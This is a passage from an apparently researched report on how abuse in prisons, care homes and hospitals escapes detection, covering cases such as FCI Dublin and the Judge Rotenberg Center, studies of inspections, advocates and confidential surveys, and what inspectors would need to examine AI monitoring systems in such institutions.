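Staff at FCI Dublin, a federal women's prison in California, sexually abused prisoners from 2018 onward, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, GAO. Since 2022 courts have convicted nine employees, including the warden and a chaplain. One employee was responsible for training supervisors in the law on prison rape while he was abusing prisoners. Criminal charges in 2021 and an Associated Press investigation in 2022 brought the abuse to public attention, and the federal Bureau of Prisons closed Dublin in 2024.

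Audits designed to address this problem were already in place. Under the Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003, auditors assess each federal prison every three years against national standards, checking, for example, whether it has the right policies and collects the right data. GAO found that auditors have no specific instructions to detect ongoing abuse, and that some prisons passed despite widespread abuse. Auditors also had trouble getting documents. The Bureau's audit contract conflicted with the auditors' handbook on how long the work should take, so auditors might not have had enough time to interview prisoners and staff.

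The prison handled complaints badly. In 2024 a federal judge appointed Wendy Still, a former probation chief, as special master to oversee Dublin. FOX 7 Austin's *FCI Dublin* reports that Still found no computer system for tracking complaints of abuse and no deadline for finishing an investigation. Without such a system, an investigator could easily mistake a third complaint about an officer for the first. And because the warden was one of the abusers, a complaint could go all the way up the prison's hierarchy to someone with a strong motive to suppress it.

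Corrections1 reported that Still thought the failures probably reflected problems across the federal system. Later evidence gives this some support. After the Bureau moved the women to other prisons, a court-appointed monitor followed what happened to them. KTVU's *Sex assault, retaliation complaints still persist across U.S. prisons* reports that in one month the monitor's findings included 13 complaints of sexual abuse, three of physical abuse and 17 of retaliation, one more than the abuse complaints combined. These are allegations, but they suggest that closing a prison does not remove the risk of being punished for reporting abuse. The monitoring continued, and the *3rd Quarterly Status Report* (2026), which covers the last three months of 2025, contains another 12 findings and recommendations.

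### The Judge Rotenberg Center and youth facilities

The Judge Rotenberg Center in Canton, Massachusetts, is a residential school for children and adults with developmental disabilities or severe behavioural problems. Some residents wear a device that gives them an electric shock on the skin when staff press a remote control. The school used the device openly. Massachusetts courts approved it for individual residents, and the school defended it as a treatment for people who might otherwise badly injure themselves. New York State, which paid for many of the pupils, sent a review team in 2006. The team criticised the school for shocking pupils over minor behaviour such as nagging and swearing.

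In August 2007 a caller pretending to be a supervisor phoned one of the school's group homes at night and ordered staff to punish two teenagers for things they had supposedly done earlier. Staff woke them and gave one of them 77 shocks and the other 29. Cameras in the home recorded the shocks but did not prevent them. The order did not seem strange to the staff because shocking residents on instruction was part of their job. State investigators viewed the footage, and the school later destroyed it. In 2011 prosecutors charged the school's founder, Matthew Israel, over the destruction. He avoided a trial by agreeing to resign.

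An earlier recording took even longer to reach the public. In 2002 staff shocked Andre McCollins, an 18-year-old resident, 31 times in one day. He was strapped face down to a board for much of that time. The school had the video from the start, but the public first saw it in 2012, when his mother's lawsuit came to trial.

The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned the use of electric shock devices to treat self-injury and aggression in 2020. An appeals court struck down the ban in 2021, ruling that the agency could not forbid one use of a device that remained legal for others. Congress gave the FDA that power at the end of 2022, and the agency proposed a new ban in March 2024. The devices remain legal for this use until the agency issues a final rule.

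The US Senate Finance Committee's 2024 report on youth facilities covered much more of the industry. Committee staff spent two years investigating four large providers of residential treatment for children. Public health insurance or child welfare agencies had placed many of the children there. The staff described physical and sexual abuse, heavy use of restraint and seclusion, and too few trained workers. They concluded that the harm followed from a business model in which companies earn more by filling beds and holding down staff costs. A vendor whose AI system harms residents is in a similar position, because the agency officials who pay for the system do not live in the building. Because the committee selected only four companies to investigate, its findings don't show how the rest of the industry compares.

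### How the cases compare

| Case | Warning signs | Safeguard that failed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCI Dublin | Women's complaints over several years | Prison rape audits; internal investigations | Criminal investigation, then the press |
| Winterbourne View | 40 safeguarding alerts, 29 police contacts, 78 emergency visits, a nurse's email | Council safeguarding; regulator; police | Undercover film |
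| Whorlton Hall | Critical draft inspection report, an inspector's concerns | Regulator's ratings and publication process; official visits | Undercover film |
| Oakden | Failed standards in 2007, a critical review in 2008, thousands of logged incidents | Accreditation; internal incident reviews | A family's complaint, then the chief psychiatrist's review |
| Judge Rotenberg Center | New York's 2006 review, the school's own video | Court approval of shocks; cameras | State investigation of the hoax; a lawsuit |

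Routine inspections exposed none of the abuse in the table. Official bodies exposed some of it, but only after something specific prompted them, such as a bruise or a hoax call. The closest to an exception was the community visitor at Oakden, who passed on a warning that the minister did little about.

Oakden passed all 44 standards and Whorlton Hall had a "good" rating, as did many services where nothing terrible happened. These cases don't show that ratings are worthless. Suppose that inspectors rate 80% of decent hospitals as good and only 50% of abusive ones (invented figures). The rating would help distinguish decent hospitals from abusive ones, even though half of all scandals would involve a hospital rated good. The cases give better evidence about why the checks missed abuse. Prison auditors looked for policies and Oakden's accreditors looked for documents, and an abusive institution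 can supply both.

Better sharing of records might have helped more at Winterbourne View than anywhere else. A clerk or a very simple computer program could have found the pattern in a list of alerts, police contacts and emergency visits sorted by address, but the records belonged to different bodies. Oakden prompted a national review of aged care regulation, published by the Australian Department of Health, which called for better coordination between regulators and a better system for sharing what they know about each provider. But more data would not have changed much at Oakden itself, because its managers already held the 3,115 entries in one system and did nothing useful with them.

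The recordings are the most relevant evidence for AI, because many of the systems now on sale are cameras with software attached. At the Judge Rotenberg Center, the abuse happened on camera, but the operator owned the cameras and controlled the footage. In the two English hospitals, the camera that exposed the abuse belonged to a journalist, who answered to an editor outside the institution. All of these cameras recorded events well enough, but the cases differed in who could watch the footage and whether that person had a reason to act on it. An AI system that flags rough handling and alerts the shift leader would have done little at Winterbourne View, where some staff with supervisory duties ignored what their colleagues were doing.

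### What case reports cannot show

Inquiries study places where abuse has already come to light, so they cannot show how common abuse is. Counts of allegations cannot show this either. GAO puts the number of sexual abuse allegations in federal prisons at about 8,500 from 2014 to 2022, or roughly 940 a year, including allegations against other prisoners as well as staff. The figure omits unreported abuse, and ranking prisons by this or any other count of complaints could put them in the wrong order.

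Warning signs also look clearer to an inquiry than they did at the time. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 care homes are abusive, and that a cluster of alerts precedes the abuse in 16 of them. If one in ten of the other 980 homes has a similar cluster, because its residents are frailer or its staff more careful about reporting, then 98 homes without abuse also show the warning sign. Only 16 of the 114 homes with the sign, or about one in seven, are abusive. Those odds might justify a surprise visit, but they would not justify closing a home. These figures are invented, and no inquiry supplies the real ones, because none examined a group of similar institutions without abuse.

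The cases probably overstate how often people speak up, because an inquiry is less likely where residents have no relatives and staff keep quiet. Both English films began with somebody willing to talk to the BBC, and the Oakden review began with a family still pursuing its concerns six months after first raising them. Viewers of a film can also recognise these harms at once, unlike a wrong risk score.

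Case reports also cannot show how often oversight works. That requires studies that compare inspected places with others. If the regulator had phoned the charge nurse in December 2010 and visited Winterbourne View that week, it might have stopped the abuse before the BBC's reporter arrived. There would then have been no film, and probably no serious case review to record that the system had worked.

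## Studies of inspection and independent visits

Researchers have tested oversight by comparing countries that allow independent visits with countries that do not, or by following thousands of nursing homes from one inspection to the next. Their findings depend partly on what visitors are allowed to see and what they can do about it afterwards.

### How a visit works

Article 20 of the *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (OPCAT; FCDO, 2006) lets a national preventive mechanism choose which places to visit and whom to interview. Many visiting bodies arrive without warning, so managers have no time to prepare. The visitors may see information about residents' treatment and conditions, and may talk to residents without witnesses. If a monitoring system has a live microphone in a bedroom, conversations there are not private, so visitors need to know about the microphone before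 they choose where to talk.

Article 21 forbids officials from punishing anyone for giving the mechanism information, "whether true or false". It therefore protects a resident who tells visitors that a motion sensor is filming her, even if she is wrong. The rule is hard to enforce because staff can retaliate in small ways after the visitors have gone, and often only a second visit would reveal it.

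The visitors then write a report with recommendations. The authorities must consider these and discuss them with the mechanism, but need not accept them. New Law Journal's *Human rights concerns for patients, prisoners & immigration detainees* (2025) describes the UK mechanism's warning that hospitals sometimes detain autistic people and people with learning disabilities long after treatment has stopped helping them. The mechanism can publish that warning but cannot order a hospital to discharge anyone.

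The European anti-torture committee made 30 visits to places of detention in Russia between 1998 and 2021, and most of its reports on them are still confidential, according to the Council of Europe. In January 2026, the United Kingdom agreed to automatic publication of the committee's reports on UK institutions.

Regulators can do more than recommend changes. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) describes how inspections work in American nursing homes. Up to five inspectors, at least one of them a nurse, spend about five days in the home. They interview residents and staff, watch care and read records, then list every violation. The home must submit a plan for correcting each one, and inspectors return up to three times to check. A home that has not fixed everything within six months risks losing its contracts with the public insurance programs that pay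 for most residents.

The United Kingdom gave the OPCAT role to existing bodies, including the CQC and the independent monitoring boards, whose volunteer members visit prisons. Each body still gets its powers from its own legislation, mainly the Health and Social Care Act 2008 for the CQC and the Prison Rules 1999 for the boards.

| Step | National preventive mechanism (OPCAT minimum) | CQC | Independent monitoring board |
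|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Any place of detention it chooses | Premises of registered care providers, with or without notice | Every part of its prison, at any time |
| Private interviews | Anyone it chooses | Staff, and residents who agree | Any prisoner, out of officers' sight and hearing |
| Records | Information on treatment and conditions | May inspect and copy documents | The prison's records |
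| Report | Recommendations; the state publishes an annual report | Published report, usually with a rating | Annual report to the minister |
| Follow-up | Authorities must discuss recommendations | Re-inspection | Frequent visits by members on a rota |
| Sanction | None | Warnings, conditions, prosecution, cancelling registration | None |

Members of a prison monitoring board visit often enough to notice that a prisoner has stopped leaving his cell, but the board cannot compel the governor to act. The Care Quality Commission can close a care home, though it may go years between visits.

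### Torture prevention in 16 countries

The broadest comparison of these methods is Carver and Handley's *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), which covers 16 countries over three decades. Carver and Handley rejected the existing indices of torture because, as they explained on International Law Observer, these showed too many false changes. They built their own score from human rights reports, other documents and interviews. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Torture prevention works but only with right ingredients*, the score combines how often torture occurs, how widespread it is within the country and how severe it is.

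They also scored about 60 preventive measures, in four groups, and looked at how each group related to torture. Detention safeguards had the strongest relationship when police followed them in practice. These safeguards include telling a detainee's family where he is and letting him see a lawyer and a doctor promptly. Investigating and prosecuting torturers came next, followed by independent monitoring. Complaints bodies had no detectable preventive effect, although Carver and Handley added on International Law Observer that they may still give individuals a remedy.

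The ranking is less secure than it looks, because the four groups affect one another. Petersen, in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, objects that the study calculated correlations without analysing how the factors interact. Suppose visitors report that police are not telling families about arrests, the police start doing so, and torture declines. The study would attribute the decline to the safeguard, even though the visit led police to adopt it. This probably happens fairly often, since APT, the Association for the Prevention of Torture, which commissioned the research, notes that many improvements in safeguards began with monitoring bodies' reports. A country that becomes a democracy may also admit visitors and stop torturing people for the same political reasons. Carver and Handley took account of politics, but its effects are hard to separate from those of visits with only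 16 countries.

The study also did not test OPCAT. APT points out that only two of the countries had a working national preventive mechanism, and only for part of the period. Petersen notes that the torture score left out lesser ill-treatment, which is the category closest to most of the harm an AI system might do on a ward or in a care home. The finding about complaints bodies probably applies best to AI. If these bodies do not deter police officers from torture, they seem even less likely to deter a hospital from using a badly adjusted camera.

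### What homes do between inspections

The data on American nursing homes are much better. Inspectors must visit each home unannounced at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. Gandhi and colleagues found that 74% of inspections came between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one. Managers do not know the exact day, but they can be fairly sure that there will be no inspection for roughly the first 35 weeks after the previous one.

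Gandhi and colleagues used daily payroll records and residents' clinical assessments to build an index of the effort each nursing home put into care. Effort was low after an inspection and rose as the next one approached. Residents were more likely to die when effort was low, and the mix of residents did not change enough to explain this. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that raising effort by one standard deviation lowers mortality by 5.4%.

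Effort rises steeply as the risk of inspection first rises above zero, and less steeply after that. This favours unpredictable visits, as an invented example shows. Suppose a home makes 60 units of effort in a month with no chance of an inspection, 75 when the chance is 10%, and 80 when it is 20%. If the chance is zero for half the year and 20% for the other half, average effort is 70. If the chance is 10% every month, average effort is 75, with the same expected number of inspections.

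In a model fitted to the real data, the threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year. Making the timing unpredictable would save 10% more lives, about as many as inspecting 10% more often at today's level of predictability. The regulator would get only 2.7% less information, because some homes would go longer without a visit. The figures for unpredictable timing come from simulations of a policy that nobody has tried.

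Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, looked more closely at the days around an inspection. On the peak day, nurses in an average home worked about ten more hours in total than usual, and nurse assistants nearly seven more. New admissions fell by 9%. Temporary discharges rose by 4%, mostly because homes sent residents to hospital and took them back within two weeks. Residents who are in hospital during the inspection cannot talk to the inspectors. Staffing returned to normal or slightly below the day after the inspectors left.

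Both groups of researchers could measure this only because homes submit payroll data for every day, whether or not an inspector is there. An AI system could leave a similar record. If a hospital turned on extra alerts the week before an inspection and turned them off the week after, a log of the settings would show both changes.

### How well ratings track quality

If every home improves for inspections, ratings overstate quality but may still rank homes in roughly the right order. To test this, Chen and Dillender had to separate a home's effect from the health of the people who choose it. They used distance, since families tend to pick a home nearby, and compared patients who lived closer to a home with an above-median inspection rating to patients who lived closer to a lower-rated one. The two groups had similar predicted death rates based on their ages and illnesses, so any difference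 in actual deaths probably came from the homes.

Among 5.6 million cases, staying in a higher-rated home lowered the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. Ratings explained roughly a tenth of the variation in homes' effects on mortality. A family could reasonably prefer a higher-rated home, but inspectors would be wrong to stop worrying about it.

Chen and Dillender also followed what happened after inspectors cited homes for 14 kinds of violation. Some citations led to lasting improvement in the problem cited, but those with vaguer criteria and lower fines had little effect. Improvement rarely spread to other aspects of care. A rule requiring homes to use monitoring technology responsibly would probably have little effect too, because it is similarly vague. Inspectors could check compliance with a more specific rule, such as one requiring homes to record who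 dismissed each alert and why.

American inspectors check nursing homes against more than 200 fire and emergency standards. In *Modernizing federal oversight of nursing home emergency preparedness*, Festa, Alexovitz and colleagues (2026) report that after Hurricanes Michael and Ian, residents of homes that met the standards were no less likely to die or go to hospital than residents of other homes. Inspectors check whether a home has a written emergency plan, for instance, but not how it changes its staffing during a storm.

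After Hurricane Ian, residents of nursing homes with overdue inspections were more likely to go to hospital, but not more likely to die. An earlier paper by the same group, *Federal inspection timing, not compliance, associated with nursing home post-disaster outcomes*, suggests that homes stay better prepared when they expect a visit, or that inspectors give useful advice during one. The difference may also arise because places short of inspectors are short of other things, such as nurses and ambulances.

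The best causal evidence comes from jails. In *Can Accreditation Improve Quality?*, Alsan and Yang (2025) offered 46 medium-sized American jails a subsidy to seek accreditation for their health care, and randomised whether each jail was offered it immediately or at the end of the study. *Innovative Investments in Local Jails* (Alsan, Hull and Yang, 2026) reports that compliance with staff training standards was about 62% in the immediate group and 54% in the other. Deaths over 12 months were about 60% lower in the immediate group. Alsan and Yang found the same pattern in deaths they counted from media reports, so the jails were probably not just hiding deaths. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the study included few jails and many of them had few or no deaths.

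With accreditation, nurses screened more new arrivals for suicide risk, opioid addiction and high blood pressure, guards and medical staff talked to each other more, and supervisors could use written records to see what was happening. Accreditation did not increase staffing. These results are more hopeful than those at Oakden, where good paperwork had hidden bad care. The jails' new paperwork recorded checks that could lead directly to treatment, such as asking new arrivals about suicide on their first day.

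### How an inspectorate fails

An inspectorate can work without complaints, but it needs enough inspectors, working computers and people who understand what they are inspecting. England's Care Quality Commission ran short of all three. In 2021 it began to replace its computer systems, assessment method and inspection team structure at roughly the same time, a combination one senior executive later called "bonkers". Dash (2024), in *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission*, found that inspections and assessments fell from around 15,800 in 2019–20 to 6,700 in 2023–24.

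Ratings went out of date as a result. In July 2024 the average rating was 3.9 years old, and about 19% of the places the CQC had power to inspect had never been rated. The wait for re-inspection after a rating of "requires improvement" grew from 142 days in 2015 to 360 in 2024. Some overall ratings combined results from inspections several years apart. A hospital could have installed a bedroom monitoring system, changed its settings and replaced many of its night staff since the inspection behind its current rating.

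The CQC had also moved away from teams that specialised in one sector. When a local team was short of staff, an inspector who knew care homes might have to inspect a mental health ward. Dash heard that some reports contained passages copied from other providers' reports. The new computer system sometimes sent councils safeguarding referrals with too little information to act on, and callers gave up on almost a third of safeguarding calls to the CQC. Many employees had warned that the changes would cause trouble, and told Dash that managers had ignored them.

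A parallel review by Mike Richards (CQC, 2024) came to the same overall conclusions. The CQC has been slow to recover. In August 2026, its *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services* still acknowledged delays, inconsistency and ratings that may not reflect current performance. NHS Alliance's *Rebuilding trust in the CQC* (2026), a survey of hospital trust leaders published that November, found that many of the 2024 problems continued, although some leaders had noticed quicker and better reports. The CQC inspects these leaders' trusts, so they have their own reasons to want a gentler regulator, but they and the CQC agree about the delays.

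American inspectorates have a simpler problem, a shortage of inspectors. Festa and colleagues report that this shortage has left more than a quarter of nursing homes overdue for inspection.

### What inspectors need in order to examine AI

*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (February 2026) reports the first investigation of algorithms by the Dutch justice inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid. It covers the probation service, which is not a closed institution but does advise on whether prisoners should get early release. Probation staff use a risk-scoring tool called OXREC in every report they write for prosecutors and courts. OXREC uses 13 facts about a person, such as age, sex and drug use, to estimate the chance of reoffending within two years.

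The inspectors asked the service which algorithms it used, and received a list of seven. They chose the four that predict reoffending for closer study, read policy documents and interviewed staff. They then compared OXREC's code with the scientific paper that published its formula, and found three errors. The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. The code also counted people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners. The weight for drug problems was 0.512 in the code instead of the published 0.571. The software's version history showed that all three errors dated from 2018, when the service began using the tool.

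The inspectors compared the faulty and correct versions on simulated cases covering every possible combination of inputs. They estimate that the correct version would have put about 21% of scores in a different risk category, usually a higher one. For reoffending in general, the faulty version set the risk too low in 75% of cases, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and too high in the rest, by an average of 6.2 points. The proportions may differ among real defendants.

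Complaints would probably not have exposed these errors. A defendant whose score came out too low had no reason to object, and one whose score came out too high would have had to recalculate it from a scientific paper to notice the error. Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, warned in 2020 that OXREC might lead to ethnic profiling, partly because it uses income and a score for the person's neighbourhood. The probation service decided that there was no discrimination and took no measures to detect or prevent it. Legal scholars still disagree about whether such a simple formula counts as AI under European law, but the inspectors could find the swapped formulas without settling that question. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, examines it in detail.

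The service has since paused OXREC and plans to resume using it after the repairs, according to the Dutch justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid). But nobody knows whose sentence or release the errors affected. The inspectors did not study how scores had influenced advice, and the minister told parliament that the human judgement behind past advice cannot be reconstructed (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid). Reconstructing it might have been possible if probation officers had written down their own estimates before seeing the scores.

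This investigation was easier than an inspection of a ward camera would be, partly because the service could list its algorithms when asked. A care home manager may not know that the new call-bell system includes software that ranks alerts. Public registers help with this problem. The Dutch ministry now has the organisations under it publish their algorithms in a national register, though OXREC was missing from it during the investigation. Without a register, an inspector can ask for the institution's technology contracts before the visit.

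The inspectors also had a published formula to compare with the code. The maker of a commercial monitoring system would usually treat both as trade secrets. Inspectors can overcome some of this secrecy by testing the device on site. An inspector could lie on a bedroom floor and time how long staff take to come, or walk in and out while a colleague stays in the bathroom, and then compare what happened with the log. The log must show alerts, staff responses, changes to settings and software versions, and the institution must keep it long enough for an inspector to read.

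Inspectors are more likely to lack technical skill than access. The Dutch investigation ran from January to October 2025, while an American inspection team has five days and a manual of almost 900 pages that covers subjects from food to infection control. Few of its members can probably read program code. The code is often the same everywhere, but each hospital chooses its own alerts, so a small national team could examine each product once and give local inspectors a list of settings to check. Preventive mechanisms are less prepared. The Council of Europe's *Monitoring visits*, a guide for them, arranges its advice by the stages of a visit and by groups such as women, children and foreign detainees, which leaves no obvious place for software.

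Power over the vendor is the hardest for inspectors to get. OPCAT's right to information about treatment should cover alert logs that a hospital holds, but it is much less clear that a visiting body could use it to demand test results from a company in another country. The CQC registers care providers, which do not include companies that only supply them with cameras. A regulator without power over the vendor can still tell a hospital to stop using any system if the hospital cannot produce its logs and error rates. The hospital, as the paying customer, can then demand them from the vendor.

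## Studies of complaints, advocates and confidential surveys

Inspectors are away from any one institution for most of the year. Between visits, a resident who objects to a monitoring system has to complain, find an advocate or wait to be asked, for example in a survey. Researchers have studied all three routes, but rarely in relation to AI. The most useful figures come from American prisons, where the government runs a confidential survey alongside its official count of complaints.

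### A grievance in an American prison

Suppose a US federal prisoner's phone call cuts out because software flagged a word in it. He first raises this informally with staff. If that fails, he can file a written request within 20 days of the call, and the warden has 20 days to answer. He can then appeal to a regional director, who has 30 days, and finally to the Bureau of Prisons' general counsel, who has 40. The three answers can take 90 days, or 160 if every official takes an extension. If an official misses a deadline, the prisoner may treat the silence as a refusal and appeal. State prisons have similar procedures with their own deadlines.

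A twenty-day filing deadline is reasonable for a complaint about a dropped call, which the prisoner notices at once. But he may not learn for a year, if ever, that a risk score moved him to a stricter wing. The federal rules excuse late filing for reasons such as illness or a transfer between prisons, but he would have to persuade staff that not knowing about the software is as good a reason.

Grievance deadlines matter because of the Prison Litigation Reform Act, which Congress passed in 1996 to reduce prisoners' lawsuits. Under its exhaustion rule, a prisoner cannot bring a federal case about prison conditions until he has used every "available" remedy inside the prison. The Supreme Court held in *Booth v. Churner* (2001) that a prisoner who wants only money must still go through a procedure that cannot award any, and in *Woodford v. Ngo* (2006) that a late grievance does not satisfy the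 rule. A missed deadline can therefore end a case before any judge considers whether the prison did harm.

There are exceptions. In *Ross v. Blake* (2016) the Court said that a procedure is not available if it offers no relief in practice, if an ordinary prisoner could not work out how to use it, or if officials block it with tricks or threats. Kyle Richards, a Michigan prisoner, said that an employee who had sexually harassed him destroyed his grievance forms and threatened to kill him if he filed more. The employee replied that Richards had not exhausted the procedure. In *Perttu v. Richards* (2025) the Court ruled that a jury should settle a dispute over exhaustion when it depends on the same facts as the prisoner's main claim.

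The US Bureau of Justice Statistics collects national figures on how complaints of sexual abuse end. Buehler and Kottke-Weaver (2024), in *Sexual Victimization Reported by Adult Correctional Authorities, 2019–2020*, report that prisons recorded 6,192 allegations of sexual misconduct by staff in 2020. Investigators confirmed 358 of them, or about 6%, and concluded that 2,337 had not happened. They could not decide 2,962, nearly half, for lack of evidence, and the other 535 were still open. Complaints about software might be easier to resolve, since software can keep a log, but only if the investigator can get the log and understand it.

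Retaliation is harder to count because prisoners who fear it have a reason not to report it. Fear of retaliation had not stopped most of the men Calavita and Jenness interviewed from filing a grievance.

### A complaint to the English health ombudsman

In his *Witness Statement* to the Lampard Inquiry, Rob Behrens, England's health ombudsman from 2017 to 2024, describes the route a complaint takes. A patient must first try to settle the matter with the hospital. The ombudsman's office then checks that the complaint is in writing, as the law requires, and that it meets the time limit, which is usually a year from when the patient learned of the problem. The complainant must generally have been directly affected by the problem, and must have no other reasonable legal remedy.

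Staff try to resolve complaints quickly and investigate in detail only those they cannot resolve this way. To uphold a complaint, the ombudsman must find that something went wrong, that the person suffered injustice or hardship because of it, and that nobody has yet put it right. Miss B's complaint about the camera in her bedroom partly met all three tests.

In 2023–24 the ombudsman's office received 27,479 health complaints and accepted 840 about NHS organisations for detailed investigation, or about 3%. The ombudsman cannot enforce its recommendations, but public bodies carried out about 99% of them in 2021–22.

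The bigger limitation is that the ombudsman may investigate only what someone has complained about. Matthew Leahy died in 2012 as a patient of an Essex mental health trust, one of the two that later merged to form EPUT. His mother complained in March 2015. The investigation ended in June 2019 with 19 findings of failure and established that staff had falsified his care plan. The ombudsman's office knew that other patients had died in the same place, but it could not look into those deaths because their families had not complained.

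Behrens wants the office to have an "own initiative" power to open investigations without a complaint, which he says all the major national ombudsmen in Europe have. He has good evidence that relying on complaints can make a serious problem look minor, though as a former ombudsman he might be expected to want a stronger office. His office received very few complaints about the mistreatment or seclusion of people with learning disabilities, autism or mental illness in long-stay hospitals, even though BBC films and a Care Quality Commission review had raised serious concerns about it.

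He says mental health patients complain less because they are usually very unwell while in hospital and have a lot to sort out when they leave. Having to write also puts some people off, although staff can take down a complaint if a caller asks. In August 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman warned that poor or inaccessible communication by public services was letting down people with disabilities, who may need that help most.

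### Advocates

An advocate can do some of this work for the resident, and some advocates can start without a complaint. The US Congress created protection and advocacy agencies in 1975, after journalists exposed squalor and abuse at Willowbrook, a New York institution for people with intellectual disabilities. Every state has an agency whose staff may enter institutions and talk to residents alone. They can sue, and they may investigate when they have probable cause to suspect abuse or neglect, which is close to the power Behrens wanted.

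These agencies can read a resident's records if the resident or a guardian agrees. If the resident cannot agree and has no guardian except the state, a complaint or probable cause is enough. An agency that suspected that a bedroom sensor was keeping residents awake could ask for the sensor's alert history on this basis, though the vendor might argue that the logs are not part of any resident's records.

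American long-term care ombudsmen work in nursing homes and similar places. Each state must have a programme, and many of those who visit are volunteers. They can visit without a complaint and take up problems they notice themselves, but they normally need the resident's permission to pursue a problem or reveal the resident's name. This protects residents who are afraid of their carers, but it also means an ombudsman may know about a harmful device and be unable to act, at least until another resident is willing to complain.

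Ombudsmen have little time for each resident. The Institute of Medicine, which evaluated the ombudsman programme for Congress in *Real People, Real Problems* (1995), recommended one full-time paid ombudsman for every 2,000 beds. At that ratio, an ombudsman who works 1,800 hours a year could give each bed 54 minutes a year, including travel and paperwork. Ombudsmen could use that time better by asking each home's manager which monitoring systems the home runs, since one answer covers every resident.

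In England, most patients detained under the Mental Health Act have had a right to an independent mental health advocate since 2009. The advocate can meet the patient in private, question staff and, usually with the patient's consent, read records. *'When you haven't got much of a voice'* (Newbigging et al., 2015) evaluated the service with interviews and focus groups in eight areas. Of the 289 participants, 90 were patients entitled to an advocate, and the rest included advocates, clinicians and the officials who pay for the service.

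Patients were mostly positive about having an advocate, but they spoke more about feeling heard than about any change in their treatment. Access varied widely, depending partly on whether ward staff understood and valued the service. It was worse for some patients with needs related to ethnicity, age or disability. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether advocacy led to better care, but it gives fairly good evidence that the patients who most needed an advocate often did not have one.

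Newbigging and colleagues suggested replacing the opt-in system, where the patient or somebody else has to ask for an advocate, with an opt-out system, where an advocate comes unless the patient refuses. Suppose a hospital has 100 detained patients, 60 understand the leaflet about advocacy, and half of those ask for help (invented figures). Thirty patients get an advocate. If an advocate instead visits all 100 and 70 accept, the extra 40 will include many who could not have asked. The advocate also hears from far more people on the same ward, and five patients who separately mention a light that blinks at night are more informative than one. But opt-out needs more advocates, because with the same staff the caseload would more than double and each patient would get less than half the time.

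The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law in October 2025, makes advocacy opt-out for detained patients in England. Hospitals will have to tell the advocacy service about each detained patient, and the service will have to find out whether the patient wants help. The act also extends the right to an advocate to voluntary patients, who will still have to ask for one. Ministers decide when each part of the act takes effect, so these duties did not start when it passed. The government expected the whole programme to take about ten years.

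### Confidential surveys and official counts

Another approach is to ask residents directly, without staff overhearing, as the Bureau of Justice Statistics does in American prisons. *Sexual Victimization in Prisons Reported by Inmates, 2023–24* (Field, Lauger and Kottke-Weaver, 2025) reports the latest wave of its survey, for which interviewers visited 177 prisons and invited a random sample of prisoners in each to take part.

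An interviewer asked background questions for about two minutes. The prisoner then put on headphones and answered the rest alone on a touchscreen, so that people who read poorly could take part and nobody else could see or hear the answers. The computer gave a random 5% of prisoners a different questionnaire, about ordinary prison life, so officers who saw a man go into the interview room could not be sure he had been asked about sexual abuse.

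Of the 27,541 adults who completed the questions on sexual abuse, 1,259 reported at least one incident in the past year, or since arriving if that was more recent. After weighting, that is 4.1% of prisoners, or about 49,300 people. The table compares this with the official count for 2020, leaving out sexual harassment, which the survey does not measure.

| Who the prisoner said did it | Survey, 2023–24: estimated victims | Official allegations, 2020 | Allegations confirmed, 2020 |
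|---|---|---|---|
| Another prisoner | 28,100 | 6,533 | 327 |
| Staff | 26,600 | 6,192 | 358 |
| Either | 49,300 | 12,725 | 685 |

The survey found about four victims for every official allegation and about 72 for every confirmed one. These ratios are rough. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *PREA Data Collections Activities, 2025* states that the two sources are not directly comparable. The survey counts people, whereas the official figures count allegations, and one person may make several. The official definition of staff misconduct also includes some acts that the survey does not ask about, such as voyeurism. The figures come from different years, although the Bureau's *Prison Rape Elimination Act (PREA)* page lists official tables for 2021–2022, which would be closer in time. Most of these differences are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

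The two sources also show different trends. Allegations in prisons rose from 7.7 per 1,000 prisoners in 2013 to 21.3 in 2020, but the survey found almost the same share of victims in 2023–24 as in 2011–12, when it was 4.0%. Buehler and Kottke-Weaver attribute part of the early rise in allegations to new national standards on prison rape, published in 2012. Prisons probably became better at receiving and recording complaints, and anyone looking only at complaints would have thought that prisons had become almost three times as dangerous. The survey can also detect a real rise. In local jails, the Bureau of Justice Statistics found that the share of inmates reporting abuse by staff rose from 1.8% to 2.3% over the same period.

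According to official records for 2019 and 2020, victims reported 82% of the confirmed incidents between inmates in prisons, jails and other adult facilities, but only 24% of the confirmed sexual misconduct by staff. Other people reported most of the staff cases, though some of these consisted of relationships that the prisoner may not have wanted to end.

Cameras seldom led anyone to an assault that the victim had not mentioned. Half of the confirmed incidents between inmates happened in areas under video surveillance, but only 2.4% came to light through monitoring or investigation, a category that also includes grievance procedures, lawyers and anonymous tips. Front-line staff reported another 11%, and some of them may have been watching a screen. Footage may also have helped to confirm incidents that victims had reported.

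### The objection about false reports

Prisoners can lie in the survey. Nobody can check their anonymous answers, and because the Bureau publishes rates for each prison, a prisoner with a grudge could make a false report to embarrass the warden. Field and colleagues accept that some reports may be false, but they note that some victims may have stayed silent despite the promise of confidentiality, and that nobody knows which error is larger.

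The researchers checked for unreliable answers by removing people who had rushed through the questions and comparing first answers with later, more detailed ones. One warning sign was answering yes to 15 of the 17 questions about abuse. Only 60 of 27,615 respondents failed these checks. This rules out large numbers of careless or wildly exaggerated answers, but a prisoner who told a consistent lie would have passed.

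The size of the gap is a better reply, because about three-quarters of the survey's reports would have to be false for its total to fall to the official 12,725, even if no victim had stayed silent. Many reports could be false and the official count would still miss most of the abuse. Anonymity also removes most of the reasons to lie, because a false answer cannot get the prisoner a transfer or an officer sacked.

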